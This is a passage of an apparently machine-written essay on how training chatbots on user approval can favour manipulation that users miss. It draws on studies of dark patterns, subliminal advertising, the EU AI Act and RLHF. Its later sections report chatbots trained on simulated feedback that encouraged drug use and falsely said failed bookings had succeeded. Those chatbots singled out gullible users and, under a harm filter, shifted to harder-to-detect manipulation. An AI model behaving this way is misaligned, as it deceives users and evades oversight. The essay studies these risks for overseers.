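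Changing the buttons had no significant effect on mood either. This is surprising because some people who chose "other options" then had to read two pages with 15-second countdowns, much like those in the original aggressive version. Many may have accepted before reaching those pages, which would dilute any effect. The result also fits the idea that people resent an accumulation of obstacles more than any single one. If so, whether a tactic causes backlash depends partly on what surrounds it, and an overseer cannot simply classify each tactic as resented or not.

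The second experiment also gave direct evidence that people missed the influence. After making their choice, half of the participants had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan, so anyone who wanted to refuse had to answer "no". A third of this group (33.4%) answered "yes", which accepted the plan, but only 16.7% said they had accepted it when the researchers asked. Half of those who signed up did not know they had, because they had read the question but missed its effect. They would have had nothing to resent until a charge appeared on their bank statement.

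Even here, people who spent longer on the confusing question were less interested in taking part in further research. They may have noticed that something was wrong with the question.

Price again made little difference, although the gap was now $30 a month. At $8.99, 19.8% accepted, and at $38.99, 17.3% did, which was not a statistically significant difference. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks this greatly overstates how many would remember to cancel, and the financial harm from such a plan depends heavily on whether he is right.

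### Recognising a dark pattern

*UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can see dark patterns at all. The researchers examined 240 popular Android apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them. They then showed 589 people 30-second videos of apps in use. Each person watched two apps with a dark pattern and one without.

After each video, people rated the app and could explain their rating. Of the 366 who gave a reason, only 7% mentioned anything like a dark pattern. The researchers then asked directly whether the app contained a malicious design, which they explained as one that tricks or manipulates users. For the apps with dark patterns, 55% of answers were "no", 20% were "not sure" and 25% were "yes". When those who suspected something later saw the design the researchers had in mind, only about a quarter said it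 was what they had meant, or 11% of all viewings.

In the dark pattern that was hardest to spot, a shopping app added insurance to the customer's basket, which could cost them money. Only 14% of viewers said they had seen anything malicious. People may notice more when they are using an app and spending their own money than when they are watching a short video. Still, the drop from 25% when people were prompted to 7% when they were explaining a rating matters for premise 2, because ordinary feedback rarely comes with a prompt. Viewers who spotted a malicious design in the first app also differed from the others in how much they expected to change the way they used, rated and recommended apps, which fits the premise's assumption that noticing a tactic affects the feedback people give.

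Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues found much higher recognition, probably because they told people what to look for. They showed 406 British adults ten screens for between 10 and 40 seconds each, and warned them that some contained elements that might influence their behaviour. Nine did, and 59% of people correctly identified at least five of them. The researchers then explained each design and asked people how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable it was, on scales from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of the nine show how differently people reacted:

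| Design | Recognised | Likely to influence me | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel site says rooms are in high demand | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Button says "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Next episode starts automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Account page obscures the option to delete | 16% | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| One button accepts terms, cookies and advertising | 14% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

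Influence can go unresented because people don't notice it, as with the account page, or because they find it acceptable, as with the automatic episodes. Few people spotted the trick on the account page, but once they understood it, they found it less acceptable than any other design. About half recognised the automatic episodes, which people rated as both the most influential design and the most acceptable. Telling users about a tactic could therefore produce complaints about the account page but probably not about the automatic episodes. An overseer who thinks that people watch too much television would have to make that case without user complaints to support it.

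Most people saw the shaming button, so one might expect user feedback to correct this sort of tactic. They thought it unlikely to work on them, but they may have been wrong. In the experiment by Zac and colleagues, shaming increased the number of people who initially accepted an offer.

### Whether recognition protects people

Recognising a tactic does not necessarily stop it from working. The hotel message was the easiest design to spot, and people still thought it would influence them. One participant was sure that video streaming and hotel booking sites manipulated them even when they were aware of it, and called this ridiculous.

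Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues found that people who recognised more of the nine designs expected to be influenced slightly less. Each extra design recognised was associated with a 0.58-point drop in their total influence score, which could range from −18 to 18. Someone who recognised all nine would score about five points lower than someone who recognised none. General awareness that websites influence people was not associated with a similar drop. These scores are people's own predictions about their behaviour, which Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to distrust.

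In a later experiment, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz and three colleagues built a realistic imitation of a video streaming service and asked more than 1,700 Americans to sign up. Participants made six privacy choices, such as whether to allow personalised advertising, and the researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time. For some people, the site made important information less prominent, preselected a less private option, demanded extra clicks or kept asking them to reconsider. These dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, even when they had been told to protect it.

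These participants knew what they wanted and had a reason to pay attention, which most people signing up for a film service lack. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on users to defend themselves. It does not show whether participants noticed the tactics and gave in or missed them. Recognition rates on websites may also be a poor guide to chatbots, since a conversation has no greyed-out button. A later section covers the evidence on AI.

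### Who is susceptible

If dark patterns worked mainly on one group, regulators could focus on protecting it. In their first experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more likely than others to accept the plan when shown mild dark patterns, but not when shown the neutral screen. This held after they controlled for income, age, gender and race. In the aggressive group, the link with education disappeared once they controlled for income.

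The second experiment found a similar gap. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a university degree. The less educated group was more susceptible in the sense that its behaviour changed more, although even with dark patterns its members accepted the plan less often than graduates who were shown them.

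Zac and colleagues tried to reproduce this pattern in a more realistic setting. They recruited 2,500 people in the UK to review the website of BeanStocks, an investment product invented for the study. After the review, a pop-up offered people the product for a minimum investment of £10. The control group saw clear buttons for proceeding to payment or rejecting the offer. Other groups saw a reject button in faint grey, a shaming message, or a "roach motel", a design that makes refusing harder than accepting. Anyone who accepted went on to a payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The researchers stopped the experiment before anyone entered full card details.

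Dark patterns increased acceptance, but neither income nor education significantly changed how well they worked. Older people were slightly more susceptible to the grey button and the shaming message, though the estimates were uncertain. The streaming experiment also found effects across income, age and education levels. The evidence that less educated people are especially at risk thus comes mainly from the two identity-theft experiments. That finding may depend on the product, the country or the fact that nobody in those experiments had to pay.

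The payment page, where people had to choose an amount, also gave them a chance to reconsider. The shaming message and the roach motel had weaker effects there, and Zac and colleagues suspect that the roach motel had caused some backlash. The grey button, the most effective of the three tactics, still increased the number of people willing to pay. It used no emotional language and changed none of the words in the offer. Zac and colleagues did not ask whether people had noticed or minded it, but the result is a reason to doubt that a tactic must be conspicuous to keep working after people reconsider.

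## What experiments on subliminal influence show

The dark patterns in the previous section were all visible on the screen. Since the 1950s, people have also feared subliminal messages, hidden in films, advertisements and recordings so that nobody notices them. If these messages could change what people buy or believe, they would be the clearest support for premise 1, because people can't resent a message they never noticed.

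### Vicary's cinema claim

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary called a press conference about an experiment in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he announced that he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during showings of the film *Picnic*. Saegert's *Advertising, Subliminal* quotes a 1957 trade magazine report that about 45,000 people had attended over six weeks, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

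Vicary never published the data. Saegert points out that the report mentioned no audience that watched without the slogans, and no earlier sales figures from days with similar weather and crowds. Without these comparisons, nobody could tell whether the slogans had increased sales.

The announcement still caused outrage. Vokey recounts in *Subliminal Messages* that Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising and that the American broadcasters' association forbade its members to use it. But when an independent company tested Vicary's machine under controlled conditions, sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not rise. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, and viewers made no more calls than usual. About 500 people wrote in when asked to guess the message, and none guessed correctly. Almost half said the programme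 had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn claim.

In 1962 Vicary admitted that his company had done only the research it needed to file a patent, and that the little data it had was "too small to be meaningful". His confession discredited the most famous evidence for subliminal persuasion, but showing that the idea itself was wrong required proper experiments.

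### Self-help tapes and hidden advertisements

By the early 1990s, Americans were spending about $50 million a year on self-help tapes with supposedly inaudible messages. Vokey mentions testimonials for weight loss, breast enlargement and better bowling scores. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues tested commercial tapes that promised to improve memory or raise self-esteem. They had 237 people who wanted these benefits use the tapes for a month, as the manufacturers recommended.

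The researchers varied the tapes' labels and contents separately, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. If the hidden messages worked, people should have improved in whatever their tape was actually designed to help, but if the benefit came from expectation, the contents should have made no difference.

The tapes' contents made no difference. Memory and self-esteem improved somewhat in everyone, and the researchers attributed this to a placebo effect. More than a third of the participants also believed they had improved specifically in the area named on the label. A company that judged these tapes by customer reviews could have concluded that they worked. Users' approval can therefore be misleading about whether a product influences them at all, as well as whether the influence is good for them.

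Advertising is harder to test because any single advertisement has a small effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 tests from nine articles. In these tests, researchers exposed people to hidden brand names, product pictures or sexual images and then recorded a choice, such as which perfume or sweets they preferred. Trappey expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the average exposed and unexposed person, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

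The average was 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07, so there was no detectable effect. In two outlying results, people had preferred the beer and cheese advertisements without the hidden images. When Trappey left these out, the average rose to 0.12, roughly the difference between a success rate of 47% and one of 53%.

Removing the two most negative results was bound to raise the average. The total sample of 3,565 counts each test separately, so a study of 425 people appears four times and one of 106 people appears ten times. The number of different people was probably below 1,400, which makes the estimates less precise than they look. The averages may also be too low, because Trappey's table marks one result, for a whisky advertisement, as a significant success for subliminal advertising but gives it a minus sign. If the sign is a mistake, correcting it would raise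 the two averages to about 0.06 and 0.2. Even the larger number is a small effect, and it depends on a study whose methods Saegert criticises.

Early positive results also tended not to last. In 1970 Del Hawkins reported that subliminal stimuli could affect people in conditions resembling advertising. Saegert reports that Hawkins and a colleague failed to reproduce the finding in 1989, and that the claim was then withdrawn.

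### Effects in the laboratory

Subliminal stimuli can nevertheless affect people under controlled conditions. *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion* (Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski, 1999) describes one experiment in which people saw irregular polygons five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Afterwards they could not tell these shapes from new ones, but when shown an old shape and a new one and asked which they liked better, they chose the old one 60% of the time.

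Greenwald, who had debunked the self-help tapes, later found a reliable way to produce a subliminal effect. *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (University of Washington, 1996) describes the procedure. More than 300 volunteers had to quickly classify words on a screen, for example as male or female names. Just before each word, another word flashed between two strings of consonants, which stopped people from reading it consciously. When the hidden word belonged to the opposite category, people who had to answer within four-tenths of a second made many more mistakes.

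Experiments show that people can take in the meaning of a single word without being aware of it, but the effect appeared only when the hidden word came a tenth of a second or less before a visible one. Greenwald concluded that Vicary's two-word slogans were too complex for people to process unconsciously, and that any effect would have worn off long before anyone reached the popcorn counter.

### Thirst and brand choice

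Some psychologists suspected that earlier experiments had failed because they tried to create a desire from nothing, and that a hidden word might still help someone act on a desire they already had. Psychologists call this priming, which means exposing people to something that makes a related idea come to mind more easily.

Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, primed people with words related to thirst. The words affected thirsty people's behavior and made them more receptive to an advertisement for a thirst-quenching drink, but had no such effect on people who were not thirsty.

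Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) then tried flashing a brand name, as Vicary had claimed to do. While participants watched a screen for a task, the name of an iced tea, "Lipton Ice", flashed up 25 times. A control group saw the meaningless "Npeic Tol" instead. Both groups then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. According to Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010), the brand name made people more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty. Another team similarly found that a hidden brand name for dextrose pills affected only people who were tired.

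Shoppers usually see an advertisement well before they reach the shelf, so Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, tested how long the effect of hidden brand names lasted. The names influenced thirsty people's purchase intentions in one study and their choices in a simulated shop in another. A third study repeated the second with a 15-minute wait before the choice, and the effect disappeared.

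The effect of subliminal brand priming may be unreliable even without a delay. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* reports two attempts to reproduce it. In the first, with 230 people, some results hinted at an effect. The second focused on the condition that should have worked best, making 146 people as thirsty as possible, and found no effect. Some evidence also suggests that people can protect themselves. In a 2013 experiment reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, a warning about subliminal advertising seemed to stop the hidden brand names from working, though nobody knows how long that protection would last.

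An AI app could avoid the cinema's problem with timing by flashing a brand name immediately before a user presses "buy", and even a small effect would add up across millions of users. Trappey compared his estimate to the effect of aspirin on heart attacks, which is also small but important in medicine. However, the effect on choice is less reliable than aspirin's. On the present evidence, an app would have to reach people who already wanted something like the product, and even then it might have no effect. The harm would probably also be slight, since a thirsty person who picks iced tea over water loses very little.

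### Why a faint stimulus does so little

Vokey explains the weak results by distinguishing two thresholds of awareness. Below the subjective threshold, people feel that they are only guessing about what they saw. The objective threshold is lower, and below it their guesses are no better than chance. In an experiment from 1898, people looked at cards from so far away that they saw only a blur, yet they named the character on a card more often than they would have by chance. The characters were below their subjective threshold but above their objective one.

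A stimulus can affect people without their awareness only in this narrow range. A fainter stimulus has no effect, and Vokey places Vicary's flashes and the messages on self-help tapes in this category. People begin to notice a stronger one. The range also shifts with the person, the lighting and where they are looking, so laboratories control these carefully. Sceptics doubt that even laboratory findings always show influence without awareness, because a cautious participant may say "I'm guessing" after glimpsing the word.

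Information theory shows how little gets through. Suppose a screen flashes one of two equally likely words, and a person guesses which one it was with probability *p* of being right, whichever word it was. The amount of information they have received, in bits, is:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Someone who reads the word clearly is always right and receives one bit of information, while someone who guesses at random is right half the time and receives none. At 60% accuracy, a person receives about 0.03 bits from the flash, roughly one thirty-fifth as much as from a word they can read.

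Even a single readable word can change a decision, but the amount of information in a stimulus limits what someone can use it to do. A subliminal flash may bring a familiar drink to mind, but it cannot describe a savings account, give a reason for choosing it or answer a doubt about it. An assistant can do all of these openly. Its user can read every word, think about it and remember it for weeks without realising which sentence changed their mind or what the assistant left out.

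### Visible stimuli with unrecognised effects

It therefore matters whether people miss a stimulus or only miss its effect or purpose. Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs and Luguri and Strahilevitz's trick question were in plain view, but many people missed their effect or purpose. Later experiments on biased autocomplete, which suggests words as people type, also used visible text.

Ordinary cinema advertisements can have lasting effects too. *Popcorn in the Cinema* (Topolinski, Lindner and Freudenberg, 2014) showed people commercials for unfamiliar foreign brands and measured their preferences a week later. People who had eaten only a sugar cube during the session favoured the advertised brands over new ones, both in what they said and in how they spent money. The paper attributes this to viewers silently pronouncing a brand name when they see it, which makes the name more appealing. Chewing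 gum or eating popcorn interferes with the silent pronunciation. The experiments had 188 and 96 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it lasted a week, while the effects of hidden brand names seem to last only a few minutes. The viewers knew they were watching advertisements, though few people would guess that pronouncing a name could change how much they liked it.

However, visible stimuli do not always have such effects, and the evidence now suggests that they are much less powerful than psychologists once believed. In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows asked students to unscramble sentences. Students whose sentences contained words associated with old age then walked more slowly down the corridor. They could see the words, but none recognised any effect on their walking.

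Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that the original effects were very large for such a slight manipulation, with *d* values of 1.04 and 0.79, but each experiment had only 30 participants. In 2012 Doyen and colleagues repeated the study with a larger sample and automatic timing, and found no effect. When they then led some experimenters to expect the students to slow down, only those experimenters' students walked more slowly. Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known which students had seen the words. If true, this makes experimenters' expectations a less likely explanation for the original result, but it does not explain why the larger study with automatic timing found no effect.

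Replication Index combines the experiments available by 2012, corrects for journals' tendency to publish successful results, and estimates an average *d* of 0.42. The confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.71, so these studies could not settle whether the effect existed. More recent evidence for behavioural priming as a whole is weaker. In a 2023 review, the preregistered studies, in which researchers had committed to their methods in advance, had an average effect of 0.02.

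Other famous results had similar problems. Discover's *Social Priming* describes an experiment in which people supposedly did better on a general knowledge test after thinking about professors. Many researchers have since failed to reproduce effects of this kind, and a prominent researcher in the field, Diederik Stapel, faked data in dozens of studies. These problems also weaken the older case for subliminal influence, because some of the strongest evidence that Epley and colleagues cited for effects on behaviour came from Bargh's laboratory, including the 1996 paper.

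The successful examples differ from the failed ones in how directly the stimulus affects the decision. A preselected button changes what happens when someone clicks "continue", and an omitted charge changes what they know about an account. Words about old age neither give a student a reason to walk slowly nor make it harder to walk fast. An overseer should therefore be sceptical of claims that scattered words in a chatbot's replies secretly control unrelated behaviour. A more plausible danger is that the chatbot misdescribes the choice in front of the user.

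### What remains of the argument

In these experiments, making the stimulus itself harder to notice tends to make it less dangerous, because a fainter stimulus has a weaker effect. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which an influence becomes more dangerous as it becomes harder to notice. It would probably be a waste of time for an overseer to focus mostly on searching chatbot interfaces for hidden flashes.

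Premise 1 holds in a narrower form, which requires tactics that people perceive well enough to be influenced by, but whose effect or purpose they miss or do not mind. The dark pattern experiments provide examples, but the subliminal ones mostly do not. People also objected to subliminal advertising even though it had little effect, as with the power saw in Nisbett and Wilson's film experiment. Governments and broadcasters acted against it because people hated the idea.

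### The EU's ban on subliminal and manipulative AI

Lawmakers still use the word "subliminal". Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems that influence people in harmful ways. The European Commission's 2021 draft of this provision covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" that were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Given the experimental record, the draft would have prohibited a kind of influence that rarely has any effect.

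*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023) discusses the criticism that the word "subliminal" is too narrow to cover the manipulation people fear from AI. On the usual scientific reading, it applies only to stimuli below the threshold of perception. The paper proposes a broader reading, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or beliefs. But few people know exactly how any advertisement works on them, so on this reading the law would need other conditions to avoid covering most marketing.

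The final Act kept the word "subliminal" and added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

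In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines extend "subliminal" beyond hidden flashes and sounds to include misdirection, where a system draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. To interpret "material distortion", the Commission draws on EU consumer law, which distinguishes ordinary persuasion from practices that substantially reduce people's ability to choose freely. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends on factors such as how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

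In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot could use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking without breaking this rule, because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. If an AI system had displayed Vicary's slogans, they would plainly have been subliminal, but a regulator would struggle to argue that an extra box of popcorn was a significant harm.

The guidelines also cover manipulation that nobody designed, such as techniques a system may learn from its training data or because they earn good ratings in training on human feedback. This makes the ban more relevant to the argument than a definition that requires a human manipulator, such as Susser and colleagues'. Under the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. The preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so the prohibition is not limited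 to unnoticed influence.

Even so, most of the influence that worries supporters of the argument would probably remain legal. If an assistant's omission led the saver to choose an account they would otherwise have rejected, a regulator might call the omission deceptive and the decision distorted, but one modest withdrawal charge is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if the assistant misled thousands of savers, or if some of them lost money they needed for rent. Flattery that people enjoy would be even harder to prohibit, unless it impaired an important decision and led to serious losses.

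The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act mainly delays and simplifies other obligations, and does not change the wording of this ban. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national authority. The saver who blames the bank for the charge will not file such a complaint, but the authorities can also open investigations without one.

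## How training on user approval can favour influence that users do not resent

According to premises 2 and 3, training on user feedback removes the tactics people resent and keeps the others. A simple formula shows when this happens, and experiments and records of real conversations give some idea of how often.

### A formula for approval

Suppose that a user's approval of a reply, A, is:

A = h + v − p·r

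Here h is how helpful the user finds the reply, v is the pleasure that an influence tactic adds, p is the chance that the user notices the tactic, and r is how much approval they withdraw if they do. A neutral reply contains no tactic, so its approval is h.

The equation expresses premise 2 by having no separate term for harm. A tactic that costs someone money lowers their rating only through p·r, so only if they notice the tactic and mind it.

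Now suppose an assistant could answer the saver in three ways, all of which the saver would find equally helpful. The neutral reply explains the account, including the withdrawal charge. The blunt reply calls the saver a financial genius and urges them to sign up tonight. The subtle reply calls the plan disciplined and leaves out the charge. With some invented numbers, they compare as follows:

| Reply | v | p | r | Approval compared with neutral |
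|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0 |
| Subtle | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.15 |
| Blunt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 |

The blunt reply is more pleasing, but most savers notice that it is trying to influence them. The subtle reply earns more approval than the neutral one because few savers notice anything wrong, and it would continue to do so until one in five noticed.

Under the formula, a tactic that users notice can also score well if they enjoy it. Suppose nine in ten users notice some flattery but hardly mind it, so that p is 0.9 and r is 0.05. If the flattery gives as much pleasure as the subtle reply, it scores +0.155, almost the same as that reply.

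### How training changes the mix

RLHF makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the result for an idealised form of training that balances these two aims perfectly. It multiplies each reply's share by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If β is 10 and the score is the user's approval, then:

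new share ∝ old share × e^(A / 0.1)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that before training the assistant gives the neutral reply 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time:

| Reply | Share before | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 98% | 1 | 95.6% |
| Subtle | 1% | 4.48 | 4.4% |
| Blunt | 1% | 0.0067 | 0.007% |

Training almost eliminates the blunt reply and makes the subtle one more than four times as common. Users would notice a tactic in about 0.85% of replies before training and about 0.22% after. A developer who tracked only complaints might see them fall by three-quarters, even though the share of replies containing a tactic had risen from 2% to 4.4%.

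This result depends on the pleasure the subtle reply gives. If v were zero, the reply would score −0.05 and its share would fall to about 0.6%. With v still at zero, if nobody ever noticed the tactic, its share would stay at about 1%, because training would neither penalise nor favour it. Being hard to notice is therefore not enough to make a tactic spread. Something must also reward it, such as users' enjoyment or a company's decision to reward long conversations.

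Developers often train repeatedly on fresh feedback. With the same numbers, three rounds would raise the subtle reply's share to 48%. But this assumes that savers don't become more likely to notice the omission as it spreads from one reply in a hundred to about half. If it became common enough that more than a fifth of them noticed, the subtle reply would score worse than the neutral one, and training would begin to remove it.

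Shapira and colleagues also show that training makes a behaviour more common if replies that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than replies that do not. When training is weak, this is roughly a comparison of average scores. When it is strong, a few replies with extremely high scores can dominate the average, so a behaviour that usually scores badly may still spread. The size of the change also depends on how varied the replies were before training. If the model almost never agreed with a particular mistake, training has very little agreement to amplify.

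The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

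They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The reward learned from human preferences therefore discouraged sycophancy on most questions but encouraged it on a large minority (30–40%).

User ratings may encourage sycophancy more than paid raters' ratings do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will increase when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. Users who press thumbs-up have usually written the prompt themselves. The researchers did not test their conjecture.

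As a remedy, they propose subtracting points from a reply that agrees with a false belief, whether or not the user noticed or minded. This would add a separate term for one kind of harm to the approval formula. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a belief only through emphasis.

### Training on simulated users

The formula predicts which tactics training would favour, but not whether a model would discover them. Williams and colleagues tested whether one would, using language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its messages from the simulated users and trained it on those ratings.

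The experiments used four settings. In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In political conversations, users liked a chatbot that shared their opinions. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it, which could improve their later ratings. In the last setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, but users could not see the error.

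Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they gave bad ratings when it admitted to an error. Users gave these ratings before a real traveller would have found out about the failure.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so its high ratings are not surprising. It is more informative that a model with safety training learned this behaviour so quickly, using only random variation in its own replies.

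Many people in real therapy-style conversations would prefer an honest answer, so the researchers also tried making only some users exploitable. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The exploitable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

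Under the approval formula, a chatbot can score higher by using a tactic only on users who respond well to it. Suppose a tactic scores +0.2 with 2% of users and −0.5 with the rest. If the chatbot used it on everyone, the average would be about −0.49, and training would remove the tactic. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can use the tactic only on the 2%. A tactic that most people would resent can then persist through training because those people never encounter it.

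In one attempt to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter removed what the second model recognised as harmful, so training favoured tactics that were harder to spot, as it does when users penalise the tactics they recognise.

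Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in several settings. Adding examples from standard safety datasets helped less, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. These examples also improved the chatbots' scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which could give a developer false confidence. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

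These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers describe the feedback in the smoking setting as unrealistic. They found similar problems in another family of models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a commercial assistant. Most importantly, no real people took part, and simulated users' ratings were the main reward. A company that gives user ratings a small weight alongside checks for accuracy and safety should see a weaker effect.

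Some evidence from real people also supports this. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators were judging correctness and had no personal stake in the answers, so they were arguably harder to exploit than users seeking comfort or approval.

### What Meta's chatbot team corrected

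Nie and colleagues' account of Meta's social chatbots describes something similar on a much smaller scale in a real product. The team tried predicting several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-down and written comments, but ended up using only predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions only helped to select example replies for training, and the team says that how to use such signals directly as a reward is still an open question.

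Over fifteen versions, the team found and corrected several noticeable habits in the chatbots. Emoji use rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions, until the team decided it looked artificial and changed the training data and annotator instructions. The chatbots also overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and the team cut repetitive phrases by 60%.

Over the same period, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The team counted this as an improvement, and it may have been one, since the replies also became less preachy. A cheerful tone is not evidence of manipulation, and trained annotators probably influenced it more than users' reactions did. But the team noticed the emoji because they looked wrong, whereas if some of the extra positivity came from praising bad ideas, a measure of positive tone would have counted that as progress too.

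### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any type were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. When a conversation risked creating false beliefs, it was usually because Claude had endorsed what the user already thought, and rarely because it had made something up.

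The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held across topics. If users had noticed the problem and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

This does not prove that the risky parts caused the good ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful one. Someone seeking relationship help may also be more likely to press thumbs-up than someone whose program keeps crashing, though the pattern is consistent across topics, which makes this explanation less likely. Users who leave ratings may also not be typical.

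A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had occurred. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for a partner or relative, then came back and expressed regret. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements received fewer thumbs-up than average. But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, sometimes acting on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret.

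This contrast fits the argument well. People can complain about a message that went badly, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it. However, the contrast comes partly from the method. The classifiers often identified a distorted action by looking for regret, which naturally goes with a bad rating, and a false belief partly by looking for remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which go with a good one. They would be less likely to identify users who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result, or who regretted it but never came back to say so.

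The researchers also tested whether a reward model would encourage these replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from an assistant and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and another model judged which were disempowering. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best reply from sets of different sizes.

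Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. This resembles the worked example when v is zero, where training neither punishes nor favours a tactic. The result is less worrying than the thumbs-up rates suggest, perhaps because a preference model trained for honesty scores such replies lower than users do. It is still far from reassuring, because a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies should have lowered the rate. The test used artificial conversations and a judge that sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

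### Advice that takes the user's side

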